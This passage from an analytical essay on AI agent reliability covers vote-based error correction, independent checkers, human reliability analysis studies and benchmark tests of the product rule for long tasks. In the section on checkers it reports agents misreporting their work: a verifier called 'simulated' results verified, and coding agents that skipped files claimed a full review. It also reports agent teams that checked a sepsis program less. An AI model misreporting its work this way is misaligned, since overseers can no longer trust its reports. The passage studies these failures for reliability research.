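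The system, MAKER, uses a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, the answers are independent, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The correct answer then wins the vote with probability

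p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k].

For a task of s steps, the analyst raises this to the power s. Meyerson and colleagues report error rates on the order of 1 in 1,000 for single answers. At exactly that rate, the formula gives these chances of making every move correctly:

| Lead needed to win, k | Error rate per move after voting | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
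| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

MAKER required a lead of k = 3 votes to accept an answer at each step. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per step.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In a preliminary test, the model answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two answers were both wrong more often than independence would predict. MAKER reduced this problem by discarding answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Even with these answers discarded, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

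Several features of the puzzle favour this method. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to plan. The current position contains everything needed for the next move, and software can count votes by looking for exact matches. The researchers also knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure the error rate in advance and choose k. Few office tasks have all these features. In the invoice task, software could count votes on an order number, but not on whether an unusual delivery note is acceptable.

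The moves were also about equally hard. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate could make a long task fail. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this happens in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where the player swaps two blocks of n pieces along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. Voting on those moves tends to pick the wrong answer, and adding votes makes this more likely.

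With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 96% of runs at n = 16 (288 moves) but in none at n = 15 (255 moves). An estimate that uses the same error rate for every step could not produce this result, because it would always give the longer task a lower success rate.

To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé have the model look ahead when its first answers to a step disagree. The model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on these predictions. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run at n = 15 and in 80% of runs at n = 17, where ordinary voting had also failed every time. However, if the first answers all agree, the system accepts the move without looking ahead, so a unanimous error would still get through.

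Voting can't correct consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In the invoice example, voting with k = 3 would raise the success rate from 81.7% to 99.99% if all errors were independent. If a tenth of the errors were consistent, voting would leave an error rate of at least 0.2% per step, and the success rate could not exceed 98.0%.

### When is a check independent?

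Consistent errors also limit how much a separate checker can help if it runs on the same model. In Checkers Jumping, the hard moves were mostly different for each model, which is another reason to use a different model for the checker. The checker's performance also depends on what it is given to read.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which the verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. The paper estimates that an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 failed runs. This estimate is based on transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with such a judge. But the estimate suggests giving the checker the original documents instead of the agent's summary, which may leave out the evidence that would reveal the error.

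The checker could read the amount from the invoice without seeing the agent's answer, and ordinary software could compare the two figures. Software can also check that an account number matches the supplier's record, and it does not share the model's weaknesses. Neither method would catch an error in the record itself.

The miss rate also depends on the kind of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The miss rates are 9% and 41%, so an analyst should not apply one rate to every step. The paper also cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the skipped files.

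People and agents may complement each other because they look for different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes how a team of agents and a human corrected errors during laboratory work. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. These figures cover only corrected errors, so they don't show how many errors the team missed.

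Agents that discuss their answers are harder to analyse. The theoretical paper *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that MAKER's structure fits its general model of checking, but the model excludes debates between agents. Wrong messages in a debate can be persuasive, so one agent's error can spread to the agents that were supposed to catch it.

Adding agents can also reduce the amount of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager and eight programmers all ran on the same Claude model. The task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

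The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs, by an average of 24 percentage points across the models. The difference was 59 points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average difference shrank to 4 points.

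Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file.

Because the two goals conflicted, the results partly reflect how the teams weighed safety against cost, as well as how many errors they missed. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smaller, between 3 and 17 points, and the lack of checking explained less of it. All the models came from one developer.

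Still, the findings cast doubt on the basic recovery formula's assumption that the agent's own error rate, e, stays the same when the company adds a checker. If the agent checks its own work less because another agent will review it, e will rise. With a miss rate, m, of 20%, e would have to rise fivefold, from 2% to 10%, to cancel the checker's benefit. With the 60% miss rate of high dependence, a rise to 3.3% would be enough. A tester can check for such a rise by recording the agent's errors before correction, with and without a checker.

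## How accurate is human reliability analysis for people?

The obvious standard for an agent version of HRA is how well HRA has worked for people. An analyst can be right about the probability of an error, which tasks are riskier than others, or what exactly will go wrong, without being right about the other two.

In an experiment by Bernhard Zimolong, 48 people ran a simulated factory under twelve combinations of incentive, workload and information load. They failed to stop a machine for maintenance in time in 2.9% of cases. THERP gave an overall error rate of 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on the multiplier, and SLIM, a method in which judges weigh the conditions that affect performance, gave 3.7%. Both methods came close, but when judges ranked the twelve combinations by difficulty, their ranking correlated only 0.38 with the real one, which could easily be chance. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues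 (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, point out that these judges had no experience of HRA, so trained analysts might have done better.

### How far analysts disagree

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, ran the first large comparison of HRA methods. Fifteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes analysed two jobs at a German reactor. One was routine testing and maintenance. The other was the response to a loss of outside power, in which operators had 40 minutes before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level.

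The teams analysed the maintenance job in three phases, and the organisers gave them less freedom in each successive phase. In the first phase, every team worked in its own way, and they split the job so differently that nobody could compare the results. In the second, the organisers chose two specific errors for everyone to analyse, mainly with THERP and SLIM, and the estimates still varied widely. In the third, they supplied everything in the analysis of one error except its probability. The spread narrowed, but considerable differences remained because teams looked up the error in different THERP tables or chose different rows of the same table.

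Boring and colleagues report that many estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, even after the organisers had removed differences in how the teams modelled the job. THERP users agreed with one another more than users of other methods did. The analysts who split the job most finely tended to overlook its most important errors, and treating each of an agent's tool calls as a step could lead to the same problem.

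The exercise measured how closely the estimates agreed, not how accurate they were, because the organisers had no real error rates to compare them with. But if two estimates of the same probability differ by a factor of 100, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

### Estimates against known error rates

Kirwan and three colleagues published a direct test of accuracy in 1997. They asked 30 practitioners to estimate the error rates of 30 tasks from descriptions. The researchers already knew the rates, nearly all from plant operations or simulators. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a quick screening method from the British nuclear industry. Each practitioner had two days.

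On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the known rate. If the estimates followed a lognormal distribution centred on the known rates, about 39% would have been within a factor of 3. For 23 of the 30 practitioners, the estimates correlated significantly with the known rates. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) notes that none of the three methods outperformed the others.

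A factor of 10 is a wide margin. Someone who estimated 1% for every task would be within it whenever the true rate was between 0.1% and 10%, so the correlations are better evidence of skill. The practitioners judged their own accuracy poorly, and were overconfident about as often as they were underconfident. The tasks resembled maintenance work and didn't require diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, so the results may not hold for harder decisions.

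A smaller study by Maguire tested HEART outside the nuclear industry by comparing its estimated error rates for flying tasks, such as landing and hovering, with US Army accident records. The estimates were within a factor of 10, but this is a weaker test because Maguire had to adjust the recorded rates for errors that crews never reported.

### Control-room crews at Halden

The largest test took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the NRC in 2014, reports the results. Fourteen crews of licensed operators faced two kinds of accident, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, each in a simple and a complex version. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 analyses of 15 actions that the crews might fail to carry out.

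Nobody could adjust their work to fit the answers. The crews did not know which accidents to expect, the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions, and the assessors finished reviewing the predictions before they saw the results.

The analysts' probabilities varied widely. With the highest and lowest estimates for each action removed, the rest still spanned a factor of about 100 on average for the tube ruptures, and 10 or slightly more for the loss of feedwater. Many estimates for the hardest actions were too low. The table shows four predictions by a team from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, which used ASEP, a shortened form of THERP.

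| Action | Crews that failed | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest action in the tube-rupture accidents | All | 2.5% |
| Lowering the reactor's pressure, complex version | 2 of 14 | 2.5% |
| Lowering the reactor's pressure, simple version | 1 of 14 | 0.4% |
| Starting emergency cooling after missing the first deadline | 0 of 7 | 31.2% |

For the tube ruptures, this team assumed that crews no longer needed to diagnose anything once they opened the emergency procedures. A team from the US regulator made the same assumption. It estimated that crews would fail to find and isolate the damaged steam generator 2% of the time in the complex version, but 7 of 14 crews failed. The crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the procedures. An analyst who lists an agent's steps but ignores its decisions could make the same mistake.

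No method gave consistently high or consistently low estimates. NRC concludes from this that regulators can't rely on a simple method to err on the side of caution, though they often assume it will.

The rankings were somewhat better. Taken together, the estimates put the four hardest tube-rupture actions in the right order. They did not clearly separate the easier actions, but the crews' results barely separated them either. Many individual analyses, however, ranked the actions in an order that did not match their difficulty, and some gave very easy and very hard actions probabilities within a factor of 10 of each other.

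One of the clearest ranking mistakes came from how analysts modelled dependence between errors. After a total loss of feedwater, a crew has to start "bleed and feed", cooling the reactor by releasing hot coolant and pumping in fresh water. In the complex version, 7 of the 10 crews whose runs could be analysed failed to do this before the steam generators boiled dry. Most analysts used a model based on THERP's dependence model and gave these crews a high chance of also missing the later deadline for preventing damage to the reactor core. All seven met it. If each had had a 50% chance of failing again, the minimum under THERP's high dependence, the probability of seven successes would have been less than 1%. The NRC advises analysts to consider the new information that reaches a crew after an error, as well as whether the same people are working in the same place.

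Analysts were better at describing what would go wrong than at estimating how likely it was. Those who looked for specific ways a crew could fail, and for circumstances that would make those failures likely, often predicted what the crews later did. Their probabilities were not necessarily more accurate than other analysts', partly because they had no reliable procedure for turning a good description into a number.

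A count of failures also leaves out why crews succeeded. In the complex loss of feedwater, two of the three steam generators had faulty level readings. Three crews started bleed and feed in time, but only one did so because it had noticed the faulty readings. The other two responded to high pressure in the reactor, which NRC calls the "wrong grounds". A tester who records only whether an agent succeeded would miss this kind of difference.

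### Different analysts, same method

With one exception, each method at Halden had a single team, so the organisers could not easily tell whether a bad estimate came from the method or from the people using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) therefore had several teams apply each of four methods, including SPAR-H and ATHEANA, to accidents on a US plant's training simulator. The teams could also visit the plant and interview operators and trainers, which some analysts at Halden had complained they couldn't do.

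Teams using the same method differed in their reasoning and their probabilities. They disagreed about how long an action would take and when to give credit for recovery. They assigned the same difficulty to different performance shaping factors and formed different impressions from interviews. Some analysts compensated for a method's poor treatment of diagnosis. The study's findings about the methods largely agreed with those from Halden.

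Part of the variation therefore comes from how analysts interpret the job, before they use any table of error rates. Estimates also vary when analysts ask experts for probabilities directly. In a trial at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, pilots, controllers and ground staff estimated the probabilities of six errors. The highest estimate for each error was between 10 and 55 times the lowest.

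### Does context matter more than the steps?

One long-standing criticism of HRA is that errors depend more on the situation than on the step. In *Context and human reliability analysis* (1992), Dougherty counted context and errors of diagnosis and decision among the field's "unfinished business". In a later example from Halden, NRC reports that every crew found and isolated the damaged steam generator in the simple version of the tube rupture. The complex version defined the action the same way, but the radiation readings that usually reveal the damage had failed, and half the crews did not succeed.

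Erik Hollnagel built the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), published in 1998, around this criticism. In its basic form, the analyst rates nine conditions, such as the quality of procedures, the number of simultaneous goals and the time of day. The balance of good and bad conditions determines which of four levels of control the worker has over the situation. The method assigns a range of error probabilities to each level, instead of an error rate to each step. The range is 0.000005 to 0.01 for the highest level, "strategic", and 0.1 to 1 for the lowest, "scrambled".

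ATHEANA, the US regulator's method, instead has analysts search for unusual circumstances in which a sensible crew would do the wrong thing. As Dawson (2007) observes, most methods concentrate on the accident as expected, whereas ATHEANA also covers deviations from it. The analyst then adds up the contributions of all the contexts:

P(failure) = Σ P(context) × P(unsafe action in that context) × P(no recovery).

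Suppose crews fail to isolate the steam generator 0.1% of the time when the radiation readings work and 50% of the time when they don't, and that the readings fail in 1% of accidents. Without recovery, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006.

The rare context accounts for more than four-fifths of the failures. An analyst who studied only the usual context would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of six, even if they measured each step carefully.

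Methods that include context have not produced clearly better numbers, though the argument for including it is strong. In 2009, Bell and Holroyd wrote that nobody had validated this generation of methods empirically. Teams then used both CREAM and ATHEANA in the Halden study, where no method consistently outperformed the rest. Methods that describe how a failure could unfold were better at handling decisions, while methods that rate PSFs were better for the execution of a plan. The NRC recommended combining the two approaches, which was one of the aims of IDHEAS.

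### Are rough numbers good enough?

*Human Reliability Analysis* (Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues, 2009) argues that designers, managers and regulators put too much faith in HRA's models, and therefore in its probabilities. It says analysts need accurate probabilities to estimate a system's total risk, for example to support a licence, but may need only a rough ranking of the likely errors to improve a design. It adds that HRA is arguably most useful for improving designs.

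This defence works best for finding weak points, because analysts at Halden often foresaw how crews would get into trouble. It works less well for ranking. The combined estimates ranked the hardest actions correctly, but many individual teams did not, and most companies would hire only one team. The defence is also of little help to a company deciding whether an agent may pay invoices unsupervised, because that decision depends on the failure rate itself.

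### Which criticisms apply to agents?

The criticism that data are scarce loses the most force when the method is applied to AI agents instead of people. When none of the 14 human crews at Halden failed an action, the 90% interval for its failure rate ran from 0.01% to 13%, wide enough to fit almost any prediction.

If an agent completed 1,000 runs without a failure, a similar calculation would put the upper limit on its failure probability at about 0.2%. With data this good, an agent version of HRA should meet a stricter standard than accuracy within a factor of 10. For an agent that fails 20% of the time, a factor of 10 would allow any estimate from 2% to 100%.

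Most HRA methods assume an average crew, but the crews at Halden responded to the same accident in very different ways. Such differences are also easier to handle with AI agents, because a company can test the exact model it plans to use. It has to test again when the model changes.

The analyst's judgement matters less when error rates are measured rather than taken from a table, and a second tester can repeat the measurements. But someone still has to divide the job into steps, decide what counts as a failure and choose which conditions to vary. The teams at Ispra disagreed about such choices before they estimated any probabilities.

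The hardest problem is still identifying the contexts that lead to errors and estimating how often they occur. A tester can give an agent a false supplier record as many times as necessary and measure how often it makes a wrong payment, but those runs do not show how often false records occur in the company's real work. The tester may also never think of other situations that would mislead the agent. In the steam generator example, if the readings failed in 3% of accidents instead of 1%, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.6% to 1.6%, even if the crews performed just as well in each context.

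## Does multiplying step success rates predict success on longer tasks?

A direct test of the product rule measures an agent's success rate on each step alone, multiplies the rates, and compares the result with the agent's success rate on all the steps in one run. Benchmarks rarely allow this comparison, because their long tasks usually contain different work from their short ones. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that completes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time. The product rule predicts that it will complete all four in one run 41% of the time. If it did so only 10% of the time, something other than its failure rates on the single repairs would have to explain the difference.

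Peng and colleagues measure the mismatch with a "horizon residual":

residual = ln(predicted success / observed success).

The log ratio is positive when the agent does worse than predicted and negative when it does better. In the example, it is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. The paper recommends that testers use the same model, tools and software for the steps and the whole task, and that they fix the prediction before running the whole task. None of the nine earlier studies it compares met all these conditions.

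### Twenty subtasks in one run

The largest direct test so far is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), from Postman, a company that makes software for working with web services. It uses 13 simulated web services, each with a series of up to 20 subtasks. In one subtask, a nightly data download fails because an access token has expired. The error message hints at how to renew the token, and the agent has to return the latest reading with its reference number.

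The benchmark has 241 subtasks to attempt individually and 226 chains, each running from the beginning of a world to one of its later subtasks. Nineteen models attempted every task five times. An agent must pass two checks. The state check looks for a value that only the correct requests return, which shows that the agent did the work. The answer check compares each field of the agent's final answer with the correct one.

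Models passed 92.9% of subtasks attempted alone and 74.4% of runs on nine chains of 20 subtasks. Wan and colleagues predicted chain success by multiplying the subtask success rates separately for each model and world, so differences between models or worlds could not create a gap between predicted and actual success. For chains of two subtasks, the prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the result, but only because large errors in individual worlds cancelled out. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4%, 33 percentage points too low.

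The nine chains do not include two others of the same length that no model passed in any run. A reference solution passes both, so they are solvable, but the grader checks steps that the agent's short instruction doesn't mention. Wan and colleagues do not settle whether the instruction or the models caused the failures. Excluding chains that every model failed raises the observed success rate. With both included, the rate is 60.9%, still well above the predicted 41.4%, although that prediction covers only the nine.

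Two of the nine chains accounted for most of the failures. In 169 of the 219 failed runs (77%), the agent brought the service to the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Two worlds accounted for 167 of those 169 runs, and models passed the chains in these worlds only 4.2% and 17.9% of the time. The other seven chains had about 50 failures in 665 runs, a 92% success rate that is almost the same as for a single subtask. The overall average was therefore only 74.4% because models usually failed two chains, not because success fell steadily with each added subtask.

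### Subtasks that did not count

The product rule assumes that every step must be right. In APIFlow-Bench, the grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on. The instruction also gives the agent a single goal, centred on the final subtask, so the agent can skip work that the goal doesn't need. Half of the successful runs on the nine chains used 14 calls or fewer, less than one call per subtask.

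The prediction of 41.4% therefore multiplies 20 success rates, some of which had little or no effect on the result. In an extreme case, every model failed a subtask when attempting it alone, so the product rule predicts zero success for any chain that includes that subtask, even if the chain's grader never checks it.

Wan and colleagues give this selective grading as one of two likely reasons for the gap. The other is dependence, meaning that a model that succeeds on the early part of a world tends to succeed on the later part too. Their experiment cannot separate the two effects because they did not grade the same chains with every check switched on.

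### Fitting THERP's dependence equations

THERP's equations for success after success give one way to see how much dependence the gap would require. If a step succeeds with probability p on average, and a is the weight for the level of dependence, then the chance of completing 20 steps is

p × [a + (1 − a) × p]^19.

GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate on the 20-subtask chains. It passed 94.9% of subtasks alone, which gives these predictions:

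| Dependence | Weight a | Predicted success on 20 subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 35% |
| Low | 1/20 | 37% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 41% |
| High | 1/2 | 58% |
| Complete | 1 | 95% |

GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of its runs across all eleven chains, including the two that no model ever passed. The 90% interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, because the five runs of a chain tend to give the same result, so the data amount to little more than eleven independent observations.

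Of the five dependence levels, only high dependence falls inside the interval. A weight of about 0.73 reproduces the 72.7% success rate exactly, but any weight from 0.26 to 0.96 would fit. On the nine chains that at least one model passed, GPT-5.5's success rate was 88.9%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.93. The estimate of dependence therefore changes considerably depending on whether the two chains that no model passed are included.

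The fit rules out the possibility that all 20 subtasks count and succeed independently. It doesn't show that the subtasks are highly dependent, because independent subtasks can produce the same numbers if only some of them count. If only six counted, independence would predict a success rate of 0.949^6, or 73%. If only two counted, it would predict 90%, which is close to the result on the nine chains.

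The repeated runs suggest that grading matters more than dependence, at least for the strongest models. If a model had the same 87.8% chance of passing each task, which is GPT-5.5's average across the whole benchmark, it would pass all five runs of a task only 52% of the time. But for the leading models, the share of tasks passed in all five runs was just 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower than the average success rate, so most of their failures recurred on the same tasks. A chain that requires a subtask the agent always fails will fail at any level of dependence. When a chain containing such a subtask passes, either the grader didn't require that subtask or the agent found it easier in the chain than alone.

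Weaker models varied more between runs, so dependence could have a larger effect on their results. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell by 26.3 percentage points when all five runs had to pass. The 19 models differed little in the share of tasks they passed at least once in five runs (85.4% to 92.3%), but much more in the share they passed every time (42.2% to 86.1%).

### When every step counts

Two other benchmarks require every part of a chain to be right. In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined existing desktop tasks, such as editing a document or changing a setting, into 347 chains of two to four tasks. They presented each chain both with all the tasks in one prompt and with the tasks revealed one at a time. The next table compares their results with the product rule, assuming equal numbers of chains of each length, which is roughly true.

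| Model and presentation | Success per task | Product rule for the chain | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all at once | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5, one at a time | 63% | 27% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, all at once | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one at a time | 50% | 15% | 17% |

The observed rates are again higher, but only by 1 to 6 points, and most have a margin of error of 4 or 5 points. For two weaker models, the product rule was within 3 points. These chains are much shorter than those in APIFlow-Bench, so dependence had less opportunity to build up. The success rates per task were also measured within the chains, so the comparison shows that successes cluster slightly, but not whether rates measured on separate tasks would have predicted correctly.

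*ChainSWE* does measure the steps separately. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) collected 100 chains of real bugs from Python projects, with an average of 3.04 bugs per chain. In one condition, the agent started each bug from a codebase where the developers' fixes had already repaired the earlier bugs. In another, it started from the code left by its own earlier repairs, with a fresh conversation for each bug. The results are averages over seven models and three ways of managing the context.

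Success per bug fell from 58.9% on correct code to 36.5% on the agent's own code. But the share of chains in which agents fixed every bug fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. Applying the product rule to the 58.9% rate gives 0.589^3.04, or 20%, close to both chain results. Applying it to the 36.5% rate gives 5%, far below the 17% that agents achieved.

The lower rate predicts less accurately because it includes bugs the agent attempted after the chain had already failed. Jin and colleagues describe agents that edited unrelated files, or fixed only the files named in the bug report, which caused a later repair to fail.

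The close match at 20% is partly luck. For GPT-5.5 in the basic configuration, separate repairs succeeded 69.1% of the time, so the product rule predicts 33% for a chain. The model repaired every bug in only 26% of chains, even when each started from correct code. One likely reason is that Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs. This removed chains made up mostly of hard bugs, so the remaining hard bugs were spread across more chains instead of clustered in a few.

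*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect when agents build on their own work. Agents scored above 80% on separate software milestones but at most 38% when they had to develop the same codebase continuously. These scores combine completeness with the absence of new faults, so an analyst can't multiply them as if they were probabilities. Agents kept adding features at a steady pace, but their changes broke existing ones, and the accumulated faults eventually stalled later work.

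### A claim that success falls faster

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report the opposite, that success falls faster than the product rule predicts. They ran ten open models with two scaffolds on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for 23,392 runs in total. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 to 120 minutes (long) and over 2 hours (very long).

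The average success rate with the basic scaffold was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long. Khanal and colleagues treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long as short ones. They cite two models that did worse than the product rule predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 33.0%, and Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12.1% of medium tasks, compared with a predicted 28.6%.

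In the full results, however, the average success rate on long tasks is higher than multiplication predicts. Raising the average success rate on short tasks to the fourth power gives 0.763^4, or 34%, well below the 50.5% observed on long tasks. Much of that gap comes from averaging strong and weak models before multiplying. It is fairer to make a prediction for each of the ten models and then average the predictions, which gives 45.6%. The table shows some of the models.

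| Model | Short tasks | Product rule, four times as long | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better on long tasks than the product rule predicts, but six of the ten did worse than predicted on medium tasks. Many of these differences are smaller than the margins of error, which reach 10 points. The average success rate also did not fall between long and very long tasks, although the product rule predicts a fall whenever a task gets longer. The data therefore don't establish that success generally falls faster than the product rule predicts, and on long tasks they suggest that it falls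 more slowly.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed faster fall to positive correlation between errors. They state that if each step fails with probability ε and the correlation between failures is ρ, the probability that a task of T steps fails grows at least in proportion to ε × e^(ρT). This can't be right, because a probability can't exceed one, and this expression eventually would as T increases, whatever positive constant multiplied it. With ε = 1%, ρ = 0.1 and T = 100, the expression alone is about 220.

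An appendix gives another version, an upper limit on the chance that every step succeeds:

exp[−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2].

Here ρε² is the covariance between failures at two steps. The invoice task is a counterexample. If all ten steps have a 2% error rate and always fail together, the agent succeeds 98% of the time. The covariance is then 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and the formula gives a success rate of at most 34%. The derivation is correct that correlation increases the variance in the number of errors per run, but wrong that this means fewer runs will be error-free.

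Khanal and colleagues report that as tasks became longer, more runs ended before completing the first subtask, which they treat as further evidence of correlation. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But a failure at the first subtask can't result from a failure at an earlier one. A simpler explanation is that the first subtask of a long task was harder, either because the work was different or because length itself made early steps less reliable, as in Zhao's experiments. The software around the agent may also have contributed, because it stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach.

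### Does the error rate change during a run?

The product rule with a single step error rate also assumes that an agent is as likely to fail at step 20 as at step 2. The relevant quantity is the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* writes the chance of getting through N steps as

(1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N),

where λₜ is the hazard at step t. Like the checkpoint calculation for the invoice task, this is exact even when errors are dependent. The product rule replaces each hazard with an error rate measured elsewhere, so it goes wrong if the hazard changes during the run.

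Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports that the error rate per step rises during a task. Nine models worked through synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps, such as updating account balances, tracking a variable through successive assignments, or applying successive edits to a short text. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve that assumes a constant error rate fitted the fall in success better than a straight line or a sudden drop did. But on long tasks, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal takes as evidence that the error rate rises.

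A fall in step accuracy isn't enough to show that the hazard rises, because step accuracy also counts steps after the first error, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from one. With a constant hazard of 5% and no recovery, average accuracy in a 30-step task would still fall from 76% over the first ten steps to 27% over the last ten.

Better evidence of a rising hazard comes from Mittal's one task with tools, in which the agent follows a chain of hidden links by inspecting each point to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with two or four links, in 87% with eight and in 13% with sixteen. If its hazard had stayed the same, it would have succeeded in 0.87², or 76%, of runs with sixteen links. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67% with eight links to zero with sixteen, where a constant hazard would have given 45%. One smaller model, however, improved from 7% with four links to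 33% with sixteen. The rates look like multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 runs, but Qwen's drop from 87% to 13% is too large to be chance.

Mittal's projections to other benchmarks are less reliable. From an average step success rate of 0.61, Mittal projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of a hundred. But multiplying 0.61 over eight steps gives about 2%, and over a hundred steps it gives practically zero. The projections would make sense as averages over many models and tasks, some of which hardly ever failed, but Mittal does not describe them that way.

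The hazard can also fall as a run goes on. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one and end the run. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, 17.6% ended early, including 6.2% at the first step. If the hazard had stayed at 6.2%, 28% of runs would have lasted to the end, but 82% did. After the first step, the average hazard was about 0.7%.

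The pattern differed between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps. The hazard for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked at the start and again near the end. The steps were practically identical, so differences in their difficulty can't explain these patterns.

Differences among the 64 experimental conditions explain part of the early peak. Some prompts told the agent to act as a child or to crave the marshmallow. The child role multiplied the odds of giving in at any given step by 8.7 compared with an adult role. Runs with such prompts tended to end early, so the agents that remained in later steps were more patient. The rules also allow agents to take the smaller reward, so doing so is not a mistake in carrying out a task. The results are therefore weak evidence about error rates in office work,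 but they show that predictions based on the first few steps can be badly wrong about the rest.

### Why the tests disagree

The residual of Peng and colleagues puts the results on one scale. The last row predicts success with sixteen links from success with eight.

| Test | Predicted | Observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 20 subtasks, 19 models | 41.4% | 74.4% | −0.59 |
| Khanal and colleagues, long tasks, ten models | 45.6% | 50.5% | −0.10 |
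| Jin and colleagues, chains of bugs, seven models | 20.0% | 17.0% | +0.16 |
| Mittal, hidden links, Qwen2.5-72B | 76% | 13% | +1.76 |

Grading probably explains much of the large negative residual in APIFlow-Bench. The invoice task requires all ten results to be right, so the small gaps in ChainWorld are a better guide to it. An analyst who used APIFlow-Bench to justify assuming high dependence between the invoice agent's steps would raise the estimated success rate from 81.7% to 89.5% without good reason.

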